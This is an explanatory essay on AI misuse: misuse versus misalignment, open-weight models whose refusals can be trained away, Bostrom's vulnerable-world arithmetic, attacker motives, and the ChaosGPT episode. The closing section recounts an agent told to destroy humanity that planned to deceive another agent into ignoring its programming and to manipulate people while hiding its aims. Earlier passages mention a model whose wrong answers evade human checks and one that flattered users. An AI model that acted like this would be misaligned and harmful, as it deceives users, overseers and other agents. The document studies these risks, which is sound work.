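# Whether people will reprogram advanced AI to cause harm

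## What it means to turn an AI system to harm

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to hurt people, steal from them or otherwise harm them. Researchers have written about it since at least the mid-2010s. A recurring claim in their work is that once capable AI is widely available, someone will deliberately use it to do harm, reprogramming it first if necessary.

The claim is already true for small and moderate harms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report from the company that makes the Claude models, describes operations its staff disrupted over the previous eight months. One involved a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. Others trace back to suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. For severe harm, people still disagree about whether someone will use an AI system to kill large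 numbers of people or cripple a country's infrastructure, and how much that prospect should count when a company decides what to release.

### Misuse, misalignment and accident

An AI system can also do damage that nobody wanted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user does, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system itself pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. The paper's example is a system whose confident answers survive human checking, although it "knows", in a very broad sense of the word, that they are wrong. Accidents involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might cause an outage by overloading a line that it is unaware needs maintenance.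 The paper also includes structural risks, which are harms that arise between many people and systems with no single one at fault.

Distinguishing the causes of harm matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should handle accidents fairly well because nobody is trying to defeat the tests, as a person intent on misuse would. Better alignment does not obviously help against misuse either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a misused system may work exactly as its designers intended. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a bad user. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

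Misuse and misalignment can overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the laboratory, which Shah and colleagues count as both. Definitions of misuse also differ. Shah and colleagues reserve the term for acts against the developer's intent, which excludes a developer who builds a harmful system on purpose. Martin's definition in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* is much broader and includes almost any catastrophe that human decisions about AI bring about, such as great-power war or lasting totalitarianism. The claim about reprogramming fits a definition between these two, in which a person intends harm and uses an AI system to cause it, whoever made the system.

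### How the worry took shape

The closest early version of the claim comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classified dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment. He complained that most safety work dealt with poor design, when the hardest case to defend against was an AI that someone had deliberately made malevolent. Even a perfectly safe system, he wrote, could be switched to the "dark side" after release if someone fed it false information, ordered it to do something dangerous, or hacked it and changed it. In his example of such a change, flipping one sign in the formula that defines the system's goal would make a program for curing cancer try to maximise the number of cases.

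The first broad survey of the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), appeared three years later. It had 26 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and it presented the findings of a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. It covered only intentional harm, and only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Earlier research on the social effects of AI had focused more on unintended harms such as biased algorithms.

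A trained AI system can do a task more cheaply than a person, and its owner can copy it to do the task many times over. The software also spreads fast; other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected more people to be able to carry out existing attacks. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. It works better than mass-mailed fraud but takes skilled labour. If AI automates the research and writing, more people can do it to more victims, perhaps without even speaking the victim's language. Brundage and colleagues also expected new kinds of attack, such as imitating a particular person's voice, and expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

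In one scenario from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, about terrorists repurposing commercial AI systems, an assassin hides a bomb in an ordinary office-cleaning robot, which sweeps floors with the ministry's own robots until it recognises the finance minister. Like this one, most of the paper's scenarios involve a specialised tool for each job, which the attacker has to find or build. A general-purpose model that anyone can talk to, and that can help with fraud, hacking or chemistry, removes much of that work.

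By 2023 such models existed, and the scale of the worry had grown with them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divided the sources of catastrophe into four:

- malicious use, where the cause is somebody's intention;
- an AI race, where competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems;
- organizational risks, meaning accidents inside the bodies that build and run AI;
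- rogue AIs, where the cause lies in the system itself.

The first category, malicious use, covers governments that use AI to entrench their power as well as terrorists. It also covers people who deliberately release AI agents with destructive goals, so an intentional act can produce the kind of uncontrolled system described under "rogue AIs". The division has lasted reasonably well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

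### Weights, refusals and filters

What a person can do with an AI model depends on which parts of it they control. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights during training by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the network's outputs. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

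Training has two main stages. In pre-training, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, which is much less intensive, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and reward it for outputs that people prefer. They teach it to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

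Then the company builds a product around the model. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The surrounding software can include filters that block harmful requests or answers, and the company can monitor accounts for signs of abuse. These safeguards are outside the model's weights, whereas its refusals are in them.

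With a closed model, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers and customers reach the model through an app or a paid connection. Both sets of safeguards stay in place, and the provider can repair or withdraw the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when outside testing showed that an update to its GPT-4o model made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Users can trivially switch off any filters that come with such a model, and nobody can centrally monitor how they use it. Hosting sites can delete copies, which deters casual users but doesn't affect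 copies people already have.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, speakers of small languages can adapt it, and independent researchers can look for its flaws. Many of these users could not afford to train a comparable model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. Downloadable models will therefore probably match today's closed models fairly soon, in both helpful and harmful abilities.

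### Four routes to harmful use

The simplest way to turn an AI system to harm is to ask an unaltered model for something it does not refuse. Much harmful work looks innocent when it is split into pieces. The code for a dating app is much the same whether its owner plans to match users or rob them, and Brundage and colleagues made the same point about drones that deliver parcels and drones that deliver explosives. Refusal training handles this problem poorly, because a model that refused every request that could serve a crime would also refuse a great deal of honest work.

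People can also try to get past a hosted model's refusals by disguising what they want, which has become harder but still sometimes succeeds.

Altering a downloaded copy is different because it changes the model itself. Further training can undo the model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests, and can make it better at some harmful task. People who want an altered model don't have to make it themselves because, according to Casper and colleagues, thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist.

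Finally, someone can build a harmful system from the start. Training a leading model from scratch costs so much that it is a project for states and very large companies, but building a harmful agent on top of somebody else's model is cheap. An agent is a model plus software that gives it a goal, a memory and tools such as a web browser. The builder can choose any goal, and in 2023 the people behind ChaosGPT instructed theirs to destroy humanity.

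Of these, only altering a model is "reprogramming" in the strict sense. The closest real case to Yampolskiy's flipped sign is a 2022 experiment that Hendrycks and colleagues recount. Researchers took an AI system for designing medicines, which penalised toxic molecules, and made it reward toxicity instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. These were designs on a computer, and someone would still have to make the chemicals. In everyday speech, "reprogramming" often also includes giving an agent a harmful goal, which changes its instructions but not its weights. The term does not cover asking a model for help or tricking it.

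The distinction matters because evidence for one route is weak evidence for another. Anthropic's cases come from a closed model, whose users can instruct it but cannot access its weights. They show that people misuse AI, but are little help in estimating how many would go to the trouble of altering a model. The altered models in circulation are weak evidence of intent to harm, because a person may have harmless reasons for wanting a model that never refuses.

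### Five conditions for serious harm

Whichever route a person takes, serious harm follows only if five things all hold.

1. **Motive.** Somebody has to want the harm. Greed is enough for fraud. For the worst cases the candidates shrink to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.
2. **Access to a capable system.** A model that agrees to everything but gets the chemistry wrong is not much of a weapon.
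3. **Compliance.** The system has to do what the person asks, because the request looked harmless, the safeguards failed or someone removed them.
4. **Skill and means for the remaining steps.** Advice on a screen does not obtain materials, run a laboratory or keep a conspiracy secret.
5. **Failure of defences.** Police may catch the plotter, a supplier of synthetic DNA may spot a dangerous order, or the target may have backups and restore its computers within a day.

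Each condition needs examining on its own evidence, starting with motive. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) took a similar approach in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They break misuse into a "Misuse Chain" of the steps required for it to cause harm, and use the chain to look for places to intervene. Restricting what AI systems can do is only one possible intervention, and they warn that it may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They favor restricting capabilities when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and the restriction can be narrowly targeted.

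For a single person the arithmetic is a product:

P(harm) = P(motive) × P(access) × P(compliance) × P(skill and means) × P(defences fail)

Each factor after the first is the probability given that all the earlier conditions hold. If each of the five is 50%, the result is 1 in 32, or about 3%, so obstacles that are each fairly easy to pass still stop most attempts together. Estimating the factors separately would be a mistake, because they affect one another. Someone with a strong motive who fails with one model will try another. A more capable system also supplies some of the skill its user lacks, so progress in AI can raise the second and fourth factors together.

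AI may also affect the other factors. Brundage and colleagues thought that anonymity and distance from the victim would make some people more willing to attack. Shah and colleagues expect AI to reduce an attacker's dependence on accomplices. They also point out that police forces, laws and social norms, which now prevent most deliberate severe harm, take time to adapt to a new technology. AI may help attackers avoid surveillance, but it may also help investigators detect the evasion, and Shah and colleagues leave open which effect will be larger.

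## Why a rare motive may be enough

Almost any one person has close to no chance of meeting all five conditions. But there are about eight billion people, and for some kinds of harm, one person who meets all five would be enough. The best-known version of this argument is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general and uses mostly bombs and diseases as examples. AI matters to the argument mainly because it could give many more people the means to cause such harm.

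### Easy nukes

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, and Bostrom credits this to luck because he sees little sign of careful policy.

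To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines what would happen if physics allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Szilard would try to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Before long, any inventive science student could work it out. If the government closed the physics departments, the people it forced out would try to guess why, and some would guess right. It might confiscate all the glass, but some pieces would remain for years. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split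 into factions that fight nuclear civil wars.

The people in this story, where a battery and a pane of glass are enough to destroy a city, are no worse than people in the real world. People who would blow up a city presumably exist in reality too, but they can't do it because enriching uranium is hard.

Bostrom generalises from the story in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including those of the apocalyptic residual. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's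 population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. Bostrom argues only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

Of the types of vulnerability he describes, Type-1 is the one that depends on rare motives. It exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. The risk depends heavily on how many actors can use the technology. If only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear strike would choose to, it isn't very alarming that a handful of states have that ability, but it would be alarming if a billion people did.

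A technology can meet this definition by being extremely easy to use or extremely destructive. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. A well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this may fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same kind of team spends a year producing a disease that kills billions after a single release. Only one group has to succeed, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. With "easy nukes", hundreds of attackers might be needed to devastate civilisation, but they wouldn't have to coordinate or even know of one another.

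All of this assumes that such a technology is possible. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the opposing view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to find capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He treats the choice between the two hypotheses as open, and thinks it underlies many disagreements about catastrophic risk. He also warns against relying on intuition. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of thinly coated magnesium, whose inhabitants might never have seen a fire. The idea of a fire consuming the whole surface would sound absurd to them, but starting one would be trivial once they understood enough chemistry. Nielsen adds that whether such a technology is possible doesn't depend on physics alone. For example, whether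 a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can fight it.

### From one person to eight billion

Bostrom says his conclusion about easy nukes "almost follows from the law of large numbers", plus the assumption that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction. The arithmetic is short. Suppose each of N people has the same probability p of making an attempt, and that they decide independently. The chance that one particular person makes no attempt is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. So:

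P(at least one attempt) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is tiny, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the expected number of attempts.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million has a motive to cause harm that no punishment would deter. One in a million among eight billion people is 8,000. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of them has the means. Then p, the probability that a given person has both the motive and the means, is one in ten billion. The expected number of attempts is 0.8, and the chance of at least one is about 55%. (The chance is lower than 80% because the average of 0.8 includes cases with two or more attempts.) If people with the motive are ten times less likely than that to have the means, the expected number falls to 0.08 and the chance to about 8%.

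| Share with the motive | Share of those with the means | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 8 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

Raising the expected number of attempts about sixtyfold is enough to take the chance from 5% to 95%, and nobody knows either share to within a factor of sixty. The formula is therefore poor for forecasting, but it is better for seeing what happens as more people gain the means while motives stay the same.

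It also leaves out time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) includes it. In that paper, E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that each does so in a given year. The probability that civilisation survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (E × P) years. Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To guess how far biotechnology could raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found about 180,000 people who had written five or more papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

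*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of those 180,000 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. If creating the plague also took a lot of money, so that only 2,755 organisations could do it, the median would be 251 years. But if just one of those organisations had a 15% chance per year, the median would drop to 4.2 years. A single determined actor therefore adds more risk than thousands of nearly harmless ones, and it is hard to tell from the average rate for the whole population whether such an actor exists.

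These results are for an imagined technology that Sotos assumes never fails and ends civilisation the first time it is used. He also assumes that E and P stay constant, which he doesn't expect of any real civilisation. Still, the lower figures in the table are less reassuring over longer periods. If the 8% is a yearly chance and each year is independent of the last, the chance over ten years is again 55%. It would be lower if the same few people had the motive every year and had already decided against acting.

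### What halving the residual would do

One response is to try to reduce the number of people who want this kind of destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual," would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%.

Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he treats one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely death tolls. The more people each attacker can kill, the fewer attackers it takes to devastate civilisation. So the number of attackers needed is also about equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between the lowest and highest possibilities, which is an even spread on a logarithmic scale.

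Let k be the number of factors of ten, or orders of magnitude, in that spread. Halving the residual moves it down the scale by the logarithm of 2, which is 0.30. This prevents devastation only if the number of attackers needed lies between the new size of the residual and the old one. That strip takes up 0.30 of the k steps:

Probability removed by halving = 0.30 / k

This is 10% with three orders of magnitude and 5% with six, which matches Bostrom's range. His examples run from one million deaths to about eight billion, or 3.9 orders of magnitude, which gives about 8%.

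The result depends on the residual's initial size. If devastation was nearly certain beforehand, removing 8 percentage points cuts the risk by about 8%, but if the chance was 50%, it cuts the risk by about 15%. The residual can also be so large that halving it would not prevent devastation, which Bostrom defines as about 1.2 billion deaths. If there were 8,000 attackers who could each kill a million people, half of them would still be far more than enough to reach that number.

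The calculation also assumes that everyone in the residual has the means to attack. If few of them do, and one attack is enough, reducing the number of motivated people can lower the risk substantially. In the worked example, halving their number cuts the expected attempts from 0.8 to 0.4 and the chance of at least one from 55% to 33%. If the expected attempts start at 0.08, the chance drops from about 8% to 4%, so halving the residual very nearly halves the risk. Bostrom largely accepts this. He thinks that when a dangerous technique is new and only people in certain laboratories can use it, screening job applicants there more closely could meaningfully reduce the risk for the first few years. The case where few people have the means is probably the more relevant one for AI-assisted attacks, at least while the steps beyond the model remain hard. Bostrom also mentions that making many people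 slightly more benevolent might help indirectly, by leading societies to cooperate better and govern dangerous technology more effectively.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed group. He suggests that totalitarian rule creates a significant part of it, and that limiting such rule and deradicalising people would shrink it. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about real attackers, but Ćirković is surely right that the number of people with such motives can change. He expects deradicalisation only to gain some time, not to reduce that number to zero.

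### When the person means well

The formula for the probability of at least one attempt also appears in an argument about people with good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who could each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each takes the step if they estimate that its value is positive. A harmful step will therefore be taken if even one person mistakenly judges it to be beneficial, which becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

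Here p is the chance that a well-meaning person misjudges the step badly enough to take it. In one of the paper's examples, the step has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

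Australia's rabbits are a real case. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin did, because he wanted to hunt them and be reminded of home. Another possible case is the design of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know it, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether this was a mistake.

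Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", which says that someone in this position should become less willing to act alone. People can share their evidence, defer to the group, or ask how beneficial the step probably is given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, a person in a group of four should act only if their estimate of the benefit is a full standard deviation above zero.

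None of this restrains people in the apocalyptic residual, who may judge the consequences perfectly well and want them. Better information reduces honest mistakes, but it could make a malicious person more effective. Honest mistakes can also give more malicious people the means to cause harm. If several developers have similar models, the one most optimistic about the risks may decide for all of them by publishing its model's weights, which nobody can then recall.

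Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but thinks institutions often contain the problem. A single city could afford to start cooling the planet with sulphate particles, but it is very unlikely to do so if the rest of the world objects, because states have learned to negotiate about such things. Markets even depend on people who back ideas that most others consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups.

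### Where the argument could fail

The most obvious weakness is that nobody has measured p. Bostrom calls his figure of one in a million plausible but offers no data for it. He points to malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, while others seem to act from ideology or curiosity. This shows that such motives vary, but it doesn't show that murderous ones are common, and he says himself that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than would hack a computer. An essay titled *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, which is true but consistent with a rate of one in a million.

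A better reply is that the argument hardly depends on the exact value of p if everyone has access. If all eight billion people had the means, the chance of an attempt would stay below 5% only if the motive were rarer than about one in 150 billion people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so the motive can't be that rare. This reply doesn't work when only a few thousand people have the means, because the conclusion then depends on the value of p, which has to be estimated from evidence about attackers.

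Sotos points out that if people differ in how likely they are to act, civilisation's prospects are worse than the average suggests, as in the example of the one organisation with a 15% chance. Uncertainty about the average p has the opposite effect. Suppose the expected number of attempts is equally likely to be 0.08 or 1.52. The mean is still 0.8, but the chance of at least one attempt is about 43%, compared with 55% if the number is known to be 0.8. Putting a best guess into the formula therefore overstates the risk somewhat.

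Motive and skill may also tend not to occur in the same person. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that someone able to release a plague today is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose, and that such people rarely want to kill at random. The worked example allows for this with a tenfold reduction, though that figure is invented. There are exceptions, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that many terrorists seem to be relatively well educated. This pattern could be weaker for organised groups than for disturbed loners.

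Amodei's main reply is that AI could break the link by giving an angry, untrained person the abilities of an expert. In the worked example, closing the gap entirely would bring the chance of at least one attempt back from 8% to 55%. If AI also gave ten times as many people the means, the expected number of attempts would rise from 0.08 to 8, and at least one would be nearly certain. The real size of either effect is unknown, but because they multiply, a modest change in each could matter more than it seems to.

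Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people may not use a weapon just because they could. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and has little appeal for someone with military fantasies. It might also take months of work, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. He answers that motives change, that ideological terrorists can be very patient, and that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". The last point repeats the argument from large numbers, so it can't be stronger than the guess about p behind it. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

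An attempt may also fail. Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons of mass destruction, but its nerve gas attack killed 14 people. In the worked example, the chance of an attempt is 55%, but the chance of a success is 8% if one attempt in ten succeeds and 0.8% if one in a hundred does. Ćirković adds that even a Type-1 attack probably needs some minimum number of people working together, and every recruit is another person who might reveal the plan. These obstacles hardly matter in the easy nukes story, where Bostrom assumes that success is easy. They matter much more for bio-doom, where a team has to work for a year without failing or getting caught. However, an AI system that encourages more people to try may also help more of them succeed. The formula can't show whether it does, because that depends on the particular task.

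Finally, the formula treats attacks as independent, although people would certainly react to the first one. Bostrom expects a first attack to give other people the idea and make further attacks more likely. It might also lead governments to guard materials and prepare defences. Neither reaction changes the chance of a first attack. If it takes hundreds of attacks to devastate civilisation, as with easy nukes, the outcome depends heavily on whether imitators or defenders move faster. If one attack is enough, defences built afterwards come too late. Ćirković warns that defences could also backfire, because heavy policing might radicalise more people.

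Sotos doubts that defences would solve the problem for long, even if people started early. New kinds of attack may keep appearing, each needing its own countermeasure. A vaccine is no use until somebody has made and distributed perhaps billions of doses, and leaders have to decide in time to use it. Amodei similarly argues that a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment. But Sotos's model counts people as able to end civilisation only if they could succeed against existing defences, so preparing defences in advance is a straightforward, if difficult, way to reduce their number.

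## Who would do it, and why

The formula for the chance of at least one attempt gives everyone the same probability, p. But real attackers have different motives, which usually limit how much harm they want to do. A blackmailer needs victims who can pay, and a man with a grudge against one town may not want to harm any others. Evidence that many people misuse AI for money is therefore weak evidence that anyone would use it to kill a billion people.

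*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives an early list of eleven groups that might build a harmful AI system on purpose. Six mostly want power or profit: militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, malicious hackers and "villains" who hope to take over the world. Doomsday cults want to end the world by any means. The other four are depressed people seeking "suicide by AI", psychopaths who want their names in the history books, people who deny that AI is risky and set out to prove it, and unethical safety researchers who build something dangerous to justify their funding. Yampolskiy's popular version of the list, in *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, leaves out the villains and the depressed people.

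Pistono and Yampolskiy write that the important thing is how often people will try to reprogram advanced AI to cause harm, but they don't estimate it. Among the groups they list, only doomsday cults clearly want everyone dead.

### Money, politics and grudges

Money is probably the most common motive for misuse, and it most clearly limits how much harm an attacker would want to do. In March 2018, hackers locked many of Atlanta's computer systems and demanded about $51,000 to unlock them. They were willing to do a lot of damage for a fairly small sum, but they needed the city to remain able to pay. Extortion with a more powerful weapon is harder to predict. Bostrom includes it among the reasons somebody might set off an "easy nuke", presumably because a threat to destroy ten cities is more believable after one has been destroyed.

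Political violence can kill many more people, but most terrorists want to change the world and need people left to live in it. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, whose goal of reclaiming Northern Ireland would have been defeated by human extinction. Torres thinks the same holds for a state like North Korea, whose rulers would lose control of their territory in the famine after a nuclear war. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, similarly says in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023) that most terrorists have constituencies and goals.

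A group that wants humanity to survive may still try to cause mass deaths. Al-Qaeda is such a group, and it sought nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom sets the threshold for the devastation of civilisation at the death of 15% of the world's population, which would leave most people alive, including most of an attacker's supporters.

Some ideologies are also hostile to modern society as a whole. Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to destroy its economic and technological basis. His bombs had no chance of doing that, but *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) says he would probably have pressed a button to do it if he'd had one.

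Some people want to rule everyone. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue that Hitler or Stalin would have taken over the world if they could, and they see no reason why a future terrorist leader or "erratic tech billionaire" wouldn't try. Such a person might release a superintelligent AI, one better than people at every kind of mental work, believing it shared their ideology. If it didn't, the attempt at misuse would end in misalignment.

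People who want revenge usually have particular targets. Marvin Heemeyer, a welder in Colorado, had fought his town over zoning for years. On 4 June 2004 he drove an armoured bulldozer with gun ports into the town and knocked down one building after another for more than two hours. Police walked behind him and fired about 200 rounds without stopping him. When the bulldozer got stuck in a basement, he shot himself. Nobody else died, although he had fired at propane tanks that could have exploded. Torres asks what someone like Heemeyer would do with a grudge against civilisation and a more powerful machine. That's a reasonable question, but Heemeyer's grudge was against one town, so we can't learn the answer from his case.

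Someone who wants to be remembered for an attack, by contrast, has a reason to kill more people than the last attacker did, at least until nobody would be left to remember it. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, wanted their attack to be as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing, which had killed 168. Their propane bombs failed to go off, but could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks the deeper motive was revenge on bullies, but the comparison with Oklahoma City suggests that the number of deaths mattered to them for its own sake.

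### Curiosity, mischief and proving a point

Computer viruses are the best evidence that people will release harmful software without gaining anything material from it. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. According to the appeal court that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. His attempt to limit how often the program copied itself failed, and it slowed or crashed thousands of computers. Many later virus writers signed their work with pseudonyms and shared it with each other, which suggests that they cared more about other programmers' respect than about the damage.

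Bostrom thinks the social and psychological factors behind malicious hacking may be similar to those behind nuclear attacks, even though far fewer people would carry out a nuclear attack. One likely reason for the difference is that a virus writer seldom sees a victim and can go on thinking of himself as a prankster, which nobody releasing a plague could do. The Morris case is still worrying because Morris didn't know how much harm his program would do, and a curious person with a new AI system may not know either.

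Some people have already reprogrammed AI for fun or to provoke. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on millions of posts from a 4chan message board known for extremism. The altered model wrote racist and nihilistic posts in the board's style, and Kilcher had it post there without telling the other users that it was a machine. He also published its weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which later took them down. This was reprogramming in the strict sense, though GPT-J had never been trained to refuse requests.

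Some people who alter a system want to prove something. In 2022, researchers made a drug-design program search for toxic molecules to find out how easy it would be and to warn others, and they kept the results under control. Pistono and Yampolskiy worry that people on both sides of the argument over AI risk might be less careful, such as a sceptic who runs a dangerous system to show that nothing will happen. People in this group don't want anyone to die, so the risk comes from their mistakes.

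### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT is the best-known case of somebody telling an AI system to destroy humanity. A YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video about the project on 5 April 2023, which had over 119,000 views within a week, according to Know Your Meme's *Choasgpt*. The project's anonymous maker had modified Auto-GPT, a new open-source program that used a language model to break a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out. Auto-GPT could search the web, save files, run code and start other agents, and people normally used it to develop business ideas.

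The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model. The maker's instructions described a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" with five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. Outlook Business lists the same goals. The maker switched on "continuous mode", which keeps the program running until it has met its goals.

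VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that the agent, ChaosGPT, searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It then tweeted about the bomb, saying it wanted to attract followers interested in such weapons. It started a second agent, also running on GPT-3.5, to research deadly weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the second agent and tell it to ignore its programming. When that also failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. At the time of the article, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

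A second video followed within days. In its written reasoning, the agent now prioritized its more achievable goals, starting with control through manipulation. VICE's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* reports that its Twitter account had reached about 2,600 followers. The agent planned to win people over on Twitter while hiding its intentions, but it tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed". It told one user that humanity was doomed and promised another a reward for supporting it. In its output, the agent acknowledged that it lacked the power and resources to destroy humanity.

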